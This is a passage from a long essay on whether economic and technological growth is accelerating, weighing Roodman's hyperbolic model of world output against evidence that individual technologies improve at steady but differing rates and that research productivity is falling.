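Population no longer follows technology, so economic output is now the better test. Roodman fits a hyperbolic model with a random component to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

His preferred series has 36 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person, which come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The total rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 dollars, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. For most dates before 1500 he has no separate income estimates, so he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This makes average income fall slightly during the fourteenth century, although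 historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death grew richer. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones.

His model for output, Y, is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σY^(1+B/2) dW.

The first term is hyperbolic growth from reinvestment. The second is steady loss, with δ normally negative because buildings decay and people forget skills. The last term adds random shocks continually, and each one affects all later growth. In a simulated history, a plague might delay economic takeoff by centuries, or someone might invent the wheel a thousand years early. Kremer's method instead treats the error in each interval as a separate draw, whether the interval is a decade or a millennium. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates were spread less than half as widely as those from Kremer's method.

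The preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Adding chance to the model was meant to make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but under this fit it is still almost certain.

That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and the date depends on the data he uses.

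| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Bradford De Long's output series, stopped at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Every version gives a B well above zero, but the predicted dates are less reassuring. With data to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047. The economist Bradford De Long's older series gave a date that has already passed.

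The fit to the series that starts a million years ago gives humanity a 98 per cent chance of never taking off economically. Roodman suggests either that our ancestors were lucky or, more simply, that one set of parameters cannot cover the time both before and after people had language, which is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BCE.

### Adding up the doublings

A little arithmetic shows what a B of 0.55 means. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, if we ignore losses and shocks. The next doubling therefore takes 1/1.46, or 0.68, times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

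1 + 0.68 + 0.68² + … = 1/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 3.2

times the length of the first.

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman. If each later doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. The whole series, counted from 2000, would take about 60 years, so output would become infinite in about 2060.

The fit to the whole series gives 2047 because it predicts faster growth for an economy of today's size than we actually have. On a curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, the doubling that ended in 2019 would have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. Neither calculation tests whether growth is still accelerating. The first applies a value of B from ancient history to a single modern doubling, and that doubling alone would fit steady growth of 3.7 per cent a year equally well.

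### What to make of an impossible result

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He asks why a model that fits the past fairly well predicts something impossible, and looks for the answer in how economists treat technology.

In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that the model does not explain. Steady long-run growth is therefore an assumption of the model. Roodman shows how growth can accelerate if people also invest in technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation people have four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4, from 2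 to 6. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. A third round would multiply output by 49.

Acceleration follows from ordinary economic assumptions once output feeds back into technology. It can happen even when ideas are getting harder to find, as long as investment in finding them grows fast enough. But this reasoning does not explain why income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman finds no equally simple theory that explains such steady growth.

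He names several things the model leaves out that must matter before output reaches infinity. New ideas take time to spread, which prevents a true infinity, although output could still become enormous. People change how much they save and invest as their circumstances change, whereas the model keeps these habits fixed. Production also uses energy and natural resources. When he adds a slowly renewing stock of resources that economic activity depletes, simulated output takes off as before, then exhausts the resources and collapses.

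He concludes that the long-run economy is unstable. He thinks some kind of economic explosion will occur if the old pattern continues, most plausibly through AI, but he also takes collapse seriously and does not rule out that the steady growth of the past two centuries will last. This is a much weaker claim than predicting a singularity in 2047. A model that can end in either explosion or collapse is a reason to doubt forecasts of steady growth, but it does not predict when either would happen.

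### A smooth climb or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history differently, describing world output over two million years in a 2000 paper as a sequence of exponential growth modes, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode has a constant growth rate, much higher than the one before. Output is the sum of the modes, so overall growth speeds up when a new mode, tiny at first, grows into a significant share of the total.

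For example, suppose a farming economy of size 1,000 doubles every 1,000 years and contains an industrial sector of size 1 that doubles every 20 years. For the first century, almost nobody would notice the industrial sector in the total. It overtakes farming after about 200 years, and its share of the economy takes about 130 years to grow from a tenth to nine-tenths. Over those 130 years, the growth rate of the whole economy rises from about 0.4 per cent a year to over 3 per cent, and it levels off afterwards. This looks like a revolution, even though each sector has grown at a constant rate.

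This view also allows for a singularity. Extrapolating from the sequence of earlier modes, Hanson projects another in which output doubles in a matter of days, and Roodman points out that a long enough series of such revolutions would lead to a singularity. The two views differ in practice because the growth rate should be rising now on a smooth hyperbola, while under Hanson's modes it can stay constant for a long time and then jump.

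Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), doubts that the evidence supports a hyperbola, in which the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth accelerated in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend. If that transition was a one-off, there is less reason to expect another acceleration.

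Whether population growth appears to accelerate can depend on a single such guess, the world's population in the year 1. Roodman starts from four million people in 10,000 BCE, and Johansen and Sornette cite about 300 million in the year 1 and 600 million around 1600. On these figures, population doubled about every 1,600 years before the year 1 and took another 1,600 years to double after it, so growth did not accelerate. But if only 200 million people were alive in the year 1, the doubling time fell from about 1,800 years before that date to 1,000 years afterwards, which is a clear acceleration. The two figures for the year 1 differ by a factor of 1.5, which is well within the uncertainty for that period.

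Agreement between published estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. They rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but Roodman notes that they were largely copied or adjusted from one another. He also found an apparent arithmetic error in one much-used estimate for early prehistory. The area and density given in the paper imply 9.65 million people, but the paper gives a total of half a million. To test how errors in the early data affect his results, Roodman raised or lowered all the output figures in line with their uncertainty, and the projected date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it does not cover the case in which the figure for the year 1 is too low and those around it are about right.

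Garfinkel had tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to size (B = 1), as Kremer's results suggested. Roodman replied that the test should be whether B is above 0, since any positive B leads to infinity, and his own estimate of B is about half of Kremer's. Roodman is right, but his point does not settle what happened before industrialization. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 put B somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5, a range compatible with both steady exponential growth and a fairly strong scale effect.

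Roodman also replies that almost any curve fits if every gap between it and the data can be attributed to error, so a proper test requires specifying how the errors behave. If an S-curve levels off in 1950 while population keeps rising, for example, every later error will be positive, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. Garfinkel did not specify an error process for his single transition, so nobody can yet say whether the data support it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, adds that a model with three separate exponentials has more parameters to adjust and should fit better for that reason alone.

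Yet Roodman's test counts against a smooth climb. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier growth. Every figure since 1990 has been unusually low compared with the model's predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and has said he is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes.

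His formal statistics do not contradict that view. They reject growth at one constant rate throughout history, which neither Hanson nor Garfinkel defends. Nobody has tested a model with a few jumps in the same way.

### Evidence that could decide

The two views differ most clearly about the period between the spread of farming and about 1600, when population rose some 150-fold. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate at the end should have been about 16 times the rate at the start. If farming was a single mode, the growth rate should have swung with wars and plagues around a roughly constant average once farming was established in a region.

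World totals are too uncertain to show which view is right, so the evidence would have to come from separate regions. Archaeologists can estimate changes in a region's population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, on the assumption that more people leave more behind. Garfinkel looked at several such datasets, and some show bursts of growth that researchers link to the start of intensive farming. Christiano distrusts this evidence because people who take up farming also change the kinds of things they leave behind, which could look like a burst of growth. He also noticed that the supposed turning points fell at different times, and suspected that any noisy series would show some. A fair test would date the arrival of farming from other evidence, such as seeds and animal bones, before anyone looked at the population curve. If the growth rate jumped soon after that date in many regions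 and then stayed level, that would be strong support for the episodic view.

China has the best long population record, based partly on censuses, and Christiano considers it the only series here that is informative by itself. He thinks Roodman's model would fit it better than separate exponentials, but neither side has published that comparison. The Americas before 1492 would be a nearly independent second case, since their inhabitants developed farming without help from Eurasia, but Roodman found population estimates for only seven dates, too few to fit his model.

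The best evidence on whether the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend would be records of wages, prices and output from the centuries before 1700. It did continue one if productivity was already growing faster in each century than in the one before. Roodman uses a French series based on such records from 1280 onwards. World population grew quickly after 1500, but Garfinkel attributes much of this to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which reached the Old World through a single historical accident. Income per person or output per worker would therefore be a better guide than population.

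The smooth curve will be easier to test in the coming decades. Roodman's fit to the whole series puts world output at $500 trillion in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019. Growth of 3 per cent a year would bring output to only $125 trillion by then. A result near the lower figure would be strong evidence against a smooth hyperbola that goes to infinity in the 2040s, but it would not show whether industry was the last jump or another is still to come.

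## The case that each technology improves at its own rate

World output is a single total, so even if it followed a hyperbola perfectly, that would not show that the technologies behind it improve at the same rate. Researchers who measure technologies individually mostly find that each gets cheaper or better at a fairly steady rate for decades, and that the rates differ enormously. Transistors became about 39 per cent cheaper each year, and American milk about 2 per cent.

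Technologies could improve at different speeds and still share a common cause, since one cause could act more strongly on chips than on milk. But if each technology improves at its own rate regardless of the others, the phrase "accelerating technology" describes only the fast-improving ones.

### Computing, communication and storage

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much information the world's devices could handle between 1986 and 2007. It covered 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to mobile phones. The doubling times and total gains below are calculated from its yearly growth rates.

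| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

The world could carry out about 190 times as many instructions per byte of storage in 2007 as in 1986. Broadcasting grew only about as fast as the world economy, yet it still carried more than nine-tenths of all the information sent by technical means. The figures reflect the number of devices as well as their performance, so part of the growth in computing came from people buying more computers. Small errors in the annual rates also compound. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012), Hilbert and López later raised their estimate of storage growth from 23 to 25 per cent a year, which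 lifts the total gain from 77-fold to more than 100-fold.

The same article adds general-purpose computers to the specialised chips in cars, household appliances and graphics cards, and this total did accelerate. It grew by about 63 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993, 87 per cent from 1993 to 2000 and 95 per cent from 2000 to 2007. Part of the acceleration comes from adding two groups with different growth rates. As with Hanson's growth modes, the total can speed up even if neither group does, because the faster-growing group becomes a larger share of it. Over the whole period, general-purpose computing grew by 61 per cent a year and specialised computing by 86 per cent, so the specialised chips' share rose from 59 to 97 per cent. If both groups had grown steadily at those rates, growth in the total would still have risen from about 75 to 85 per cent a year. The rest of the acceleration came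 from specialised computing itself, which sped up as graphics processors overtook the simpler chips that control appliances.

### Decades of cost data

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his collaborators have made the broadest comparisons of costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from memory chips to beer, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They used the data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, did nearly as well as the best formula they tried. Information technologies improved quickly, but their cost curves had the same form as the others.

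Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined 66 technologies and found a statistically significant fall in cost in 53 of them. The table shows some of their estimates converted into halving times.

| Technology | Yearly figures | Fall in cost per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
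| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| American milk | 79 | 2% | 35 years |
| Carbon black, a pigment | 9 | 1% | about 70 years |

Some technologies did not get cheaper. After inflation, coal cost about as much when the paper was written as it had in 1890, and nuclear power had become more expensive.

Farmer and Lafond model each technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

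y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is that year's random shock. After a bad year, costs do not return to an old trend line but continue from their new level. Errors therefore accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the variance of the error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical size of a shock. The τ inside the brackets reflects future shocks, and the τ²/m reflects uncertainty about the drift. For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With 33 past changes to go on, a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of a factor of 1.7 in either direction. Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, so a few lucky years can easily pass for acceleration.

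Steady growth fits these series well, but most of them are too short and noisy to reveal a slow acceleration. If the rate at which transistors got cheaper had itself risen by 1.2 per cent a year, as Kurzweil's formula implies for computing, it would have averaged about 0.44 in logarithmic units in the first half of the series and 0.56 in the second. But with shocks as large as those in the transistor data, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 0.08, so a gap of 0.12 could easily arise by chance. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over longer periods find superexponential improvement. Their results are good evidence that technologies improve at different rates, but much weaker evidence that each rate is constant.

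### Wright's law

The best forecasts in Nagy and colleagues' comparison came from a rule that does not mention time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. As a formula,

C = C₁ · X^(−w),

where C is the cost of one unit, X is cumulative production and C₁ is the cost of the first unit. If each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20 per cent, w is about 0.32. The usual explanation is learning by doing: workers and engineers find better methods as they gain experience. Larger factories and more research could produce the same pattern.

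Wright's law is hard to tell from a time trend when production itself grows exponentially. If X = X₀ · e^(rt), then

C = C₁ · X₀^(−w) · e^(−wrt),

so cost falls exponentially at the rate wr. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 7 per cent a year. Someone who believes in learning by doing and someone who believes that progress comes with time would make the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential production in almost every series. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that the two laws have the same expected forecast error if production grows at a constant rate. On data for 51 products, the two performed similarly.

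The Second World War helps to separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of time, because governments suddenly ordered huge numbers of weapons for reasons unrelated to cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of wartime military products, which found that accumulated experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. This is one of the few measurements of society's effect on technology.

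Lower prices also increase demand, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a 1 per cent fall in cost raises yearly production by ε per cent. Yearly production, dX/dt, is then proportional to C^(−ε), and so to X^(wε). This gives hyperbolic growth if wε is greater than 1, and exponential growth if it equals 1. If wε is less than 1, the growth rate falls unless something else, such as rising incomes, keeps increasing demand. With w at 0.32, a 1 per cent price cut would have to raise sales by more than 3.1 per cent for growth to accelerate. Few products are likely to keep up that response for long, since buyers eventually have enough of them. Learning by doing can therefore link technology and society without making either accelerate.

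### Estimates for 1,757 technologies

Measuring improvement directly requires decades of comparable figures, which hardly anyone has collected for software or clinical medicine. The engineer Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT first measured the rate of improvement in 30 technological domains, each a set of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Singh and colleagues then used patents to estimate rates for nearly all other technologies.

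They took about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015, which examiners had filed under both an American and an international classification. Patents that shared a class in both systems formed a domain. This produced 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents each, covering 97 per cent of the total. For each patent, they calculated how often it lay on the chains of citations that connect other patents, a measure called centrality. In the 30 domains with measured improvement rates, average centrality correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. They fitted an equation to this relationship and used it to estimate rates for all the domains. Centrality runs from 0 to 1, and each increase of 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by almost 1.9.

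Domains improve by an average of 19 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent of them improve by less than 12.5 per cent. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, whose estimated rate is 36.5 per cent a year. Devices for removing hair and wrinkles improve the slowest, at 1.9 per cent, and software for managing computer networks improves the fastest, at 229 per cent.

The highest estimates in this range are the least reliable. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports directly measured rates of 3 to 65 per cent a year, so the estimates for the fastest software are far above any measured rate that could have been used to calibrate the equation. The method also gives each domain a single rate for the whole period, so it cannot detect acceleration.

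The number of patents in a technology has little to do with how fast it improves. Network management has about 65,000 patents and an estimated improvement rate of 229 per cent, while enzyme methods for making or detecting biological molecules have about 59,000 patents and an estimated rate of 5.6 per cent. If patents are a fair measure of research effort, similar effort improves some technologies far more than others.

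### One pool of ideas, many speeds

Basnet and Magee explain how technologies could draw on a common source yet improve at different rates. In their model, inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for example, realised that a pilot must actively control an aircraft much as a cyclist controls a bicycle. A larger stock of ideas allows more combinations, so the stock grows exponentially as long as science keeps adding basic new ideas.

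All technologies draw on this stock, but some make better use of it. If a product's parts interact strongly, improving one part often causes trouble in another. Engineers can divide a chip that processes information into fairly independent modules. Machines that carry power are harder to divide, because their parts have to match each other and side effects such as heat and corrosion interfere. Technologies also differ in how much they gain from a change of scale. Doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40 per cent, while other products gain little from being larger or smaller.

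The model shows that technologies with a common cause can still improve at different rates. The model does not produce acceleration, because its stock of ideas grows at a constant rate. But if that rate rose, every technology drawing on the stock should improve faster, including the slow ones.

### Do growth rates move together?

If one process drives many technologies, their growth rates should rise and fall together, and a burst of progress in one field should speed up progress in the fields that build on it, perhaps after a delay. Farmer and Lafond's model cannot show such links because it treats each technology's shocks separately.

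Technologies within computing have slowed at different times. Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004. Hard-drive prices rose after floods destroyed factories in Thailand in October 2011, and then stayed fairly flat. Computations per dollar kept improving exponentially through both events. If even closely related technologies can slow separately, any process that drives them all must leave room for strong causes specific to each one.

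The best evidence for links between technologies comes from *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (2020). Pichler, Lafond and Farmer studied nearly 10 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They divided the patents into about 650 fields and used citations from 1947 onwards to work out which fields drew on which others. They then compared each field's growth in patenting with the average growth of the fields it cited.

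Fields that cited fast-growing fields also tended to grow fast. The correlation was stronger over ten years than over one, and it has tended to strengthen since the 1940s. The correlation disappeared when the researchers redirected the citations at random. A rise in patenting everywhere could not produce this result, because it would lift all fields equally, but a boom confined to a group of related fields could, even if no ideas passed between them. Fields may also depend on the same component. For example, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* notes that computers owe much of their progress to better integrated circuits.

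Pichler and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which new knowledge in a field depends on research effort and on existing knowledge, both in that field and in the fields it cites. In one of their examples, research effort grows by 2 per cent a year in one field and 5 per cent in another. Without links between the fields, knowledge grows at the same rates. If each field draws equally on its own knowledge and the other's, the rates become 2.75 and 4.25 per cent, so the links narrow the gap but don't close it. If research effort in the slower field then grows by 4 per cent instead of 2, knowledge grows by 4.25 per cent in that field and 4.75 per cent in the other, where research effort still grows by 5 per cent.

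Whether such links can produce acceleration depends on a number they call β, which measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to create more. In a single field, with research effort R and knowledge K,

dK/dt = θ · R^α · K^β,

where θ is the field's productivity and α measures how much research effort matters. If β is below 1, steady exponential growth in research leads in the long run to steady exponential growth in knowledge. At β = 1, the growth rate of knowledge itself grows exponentially, which is the case Kurzweil assumes. Above 1, growth becomes explosive. The researchers estimate β at 0.85 from yearly changes in patenting and 0.94 from ten-year changes. By these estimates, technologies help one another a great deal, but knowledge accelerates only if research effort grows at a rising rate.

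That result counts against Kurzweil's model, but not decisively. To estimate β, the researchers assumed that each field had settled into its long-run growth rate, an assumption that favours a value below 1. Their main equation also has no separate term for events that affect every field in the same year, so a change in patent law could look like knowledge passing between fields.

Their forecasts are more persuasive, because the model could have failed. The researchers fitted the model to data up to 2002 and used it to predict the number of patents in each field from 2003 to 2017. Including the links between fields reduced the average error by about 20 percentage points compared with forecasts that treated each field alone, and improved the forecasts for 63 per cent of the fields. When the researchers also gave the model the later growth of neighbouring fields, the average reduction rose to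 28 points.

All this concerns the number of patents, and patents are an imperfect guide to both progress and influence. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) notes that patent law and examination procedures affect citations, and traces links through the wording of 6.5 million patent abstracts instead. More importantly, Magee and others found that products can improve at a steady exponential rate even when patenting in their field does not grow exponentially. Patenting in two fields might therefore speed up together even if improvements in cost or performance do not. Nobody has yet shown that cost improvements pass from one technology to another across a similarly broad range of fields.

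### When a field becomes an information technology

Defenders of a single process reply that slow fields will speed up once they become information technologies. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote Kurzweil as claiming exponential growth for information technology in all its aspects. Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler make the same argument about medicine in their book *Abundance*. Singh and colleagues estimate that 106 of the 174 domains in computing and communication improve faster than integrated circuits, compared with about 6 per cent of the other domains. Information technologies usually improve quickly, but that does not show that a slow field speeds up when it becomes digital.

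Progress in information technologies can also slow down. For 20 years, manufacturers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, doubled the capacity of a chip every 18 months. Muehlhauser and Rieber report that the doubling time rose to two years from 1998 and to four years between 2006 and 2010.

DNA sequencing is the reply's best example, since its cost fell faster than that of transistors. But the estimated fall of 57 per cent a year comes from only 13 yearly figures, all from before 2016, and the shocks were about as large as the average change. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 75 per cent. An average over such a short period also cannot separate the effect of cheaper computing from that of better chemistry.

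Batteries and drugs offer less support. The patent-based estimates of improvement are 13.3 per cent a year for batteries and fuel cells and 7.1 per cent for pharmaceuticals, which imply doubling times of about five and ten years. Engines show why digital tools may not change the pace of a whole field. Software that measures and calculates how an engine is running improves by an estimated 176 per cent a year, while the engines themselves improve by 14 per cent. The gap would still be large if the software figure were several times too high.

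A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that computing makes up half the cost of developing a drug and halves in price every two years, while the cost of laboratory work and clinical trials stays the same. The total cost falls by 25 per cent in the first two years and by about 17 per cent in the next two. After ten years it is still above half its original level, and it could not fall below half even if computing were free. The part that improves most slowly therefore comes to dominate a project's costs, whereas the world's total computing capacity came to be dominated by its fastest-growing part.

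The patent estimates stop in 2015, so they cannot show whether drug discovery or battery design has sped up since. For the reply to hold, a slow field's own performance, such as new drugs approved per dollar or energy stored per dollar, would have to improve faster after the field adopted digital methods. The faster rate would also have to last after computing had shrunk to a small share of the cost.

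## The case that progress is slowing

Drug research has produced fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar for most of the computer age. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites figures showing that US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Companies kept up the flow of new drugs by spending far more on research. Economists who expect a slowdown think much of modern growth works this way. They argue that technology has kept improving at a steady rate only because research effort has risen fast, and that effort cannot rise that fast forever.

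### Paying more for the same growth

The best evidence comes from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of college-educated men. If that average is $100,000, an industry that spends $10 billion on research has 100,000 effective researchers, even if some of the money goes to equipment. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially.

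Moore's law shows how the calculation works. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Research effort rose by a factor of 18 over the same period. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 depending on how much of the spending by large electronics firms one counts.

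Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise for farming, medicine and the whole US economy.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
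| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared growth in crop yields with spending on research to raise them. This measure of research productivity generally fell, though for cotton it rose slightly when the spending included work on pesticides and other crop protection. For diseases, the paper compared years of life saved with the number of published studies. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. But cancer research had become more productive in the decade before 1985, so a field's research productivity does not always fall steadily.

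Economy-wide figures include growth from new industries, so they address the reply Kurzweil would make, that new paradigms replace exhausted ones. Productivity growth was fairly stable or falling from the 1930s onwards, while research effort rose 23-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the search for new products could be as productive as ever if all the extra research went into improving existing ones, but they consider this unlikely. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, cites a later study that applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline in research productivity.

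The term "research productivity" is slightly misleading, because it measures percentage growth per researcher. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the start. The results therefore don't show that researchers have become less inventive. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

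They do show what steady growth costs. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use to explain the pattern,

growth rate of A = a · S / A^d,

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers, a is a constant, and d measures how quickly research gets harder. For A to grow at a steady rate, S has to grow d times as fast. They estimate d at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy, which became 3.1 in the version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. By this measure, chips are an easy field. Research productivity fell quickly there because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers.

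US research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year after the 1930s. Dividing that rate by d, which is 3.1, gives the technological growth it can support, about 1.4 per cent a year. If research effort grew by only 1 per cent a year, technology would eventually grow by about 0.3 per cent. A country can keep raising the share of its graduates in research for decades, but that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Training also takes longer. Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors are older when they file their first patent and work in larger teams, presumably because they have more to learn before they can add anything new.

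### Gordon's one-off century

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that growth slowed because electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, and most of these changes could happen only once. By his figures, output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Computers and the Internet brought a revival between 1996 and 2004, which he regards as temporary. He forecast growth of 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040.

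Growth has so far been faster than that. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming has risen by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates are a poor guide because they fluctuate and change with each revision. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised growth at 5.2 per cent for the third quarter of 2025. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.4 per cent in September and 2.1 per cent two months later. Changes over a full year are steadier. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported a rise of 2.2 per cent for the year to the second quarter of 2026, before the latest revision, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported a rise of 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter.

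Gordon's forecast covers the whole economy, where output per hour usually grows a little more slowly than in private business, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. If growth of 2.2 per cent lasts, output per hour will double in about 32 years instead of 46. That rate is faster than in the years after 2007, but it is only about the United States' average since 1947 and is below the rate of 1920 to 1970. Gordon's forecast looks too low, but his larger claim that nothing since has matched the great inventions still holds.

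### Counting inventions and disruptive papers

In a 2005 paper, Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, tried to measure the rate of innovation. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. He estimated the rate in his own time at seven innovations a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600.

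Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. Seven innovations per billion people per year means about four a year for the 600 million people alive around 1600, but about 42 for the six billion alive in 2000, so by his own figures the world was producing ten times as many. The total matters more for the pace of technology, since any number of people can use the same idea. The rate per person gives some indication of how hard innovation has become, as research productivity does, though most of the people in his calculation were not trying to invent anything.

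John Smart replied to Huebner in the same year. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* describes his review as discussing the reasons for an "apparent decline" that several scholars had noticed. Smart thought that innovation had moved inside machines, where people no longer notice it. His example was the modern car, whose design and manufacture depend on much computation that no historian would list as an invention. This is plausible, but hidden innovation should still make products such as cars cheaper or better. If nobody can find such improvements, Smart's reply only explains away the evidence against acceleration.

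Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to look for a slowdown. Their 2023 paper in *Nature* covers 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents, and uses an index that runs from −1 to 1. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors cite it without citing the older work it drew on, and the index is high; if they cite both, it is low. For example, if six later papers cite only the study, two cite both the study and its sources, and two cite only the sources, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

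The average disruptiveness of scientific papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field studied, and that of patents fell by about 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the average could have fallen because researchers published many more minor papers.

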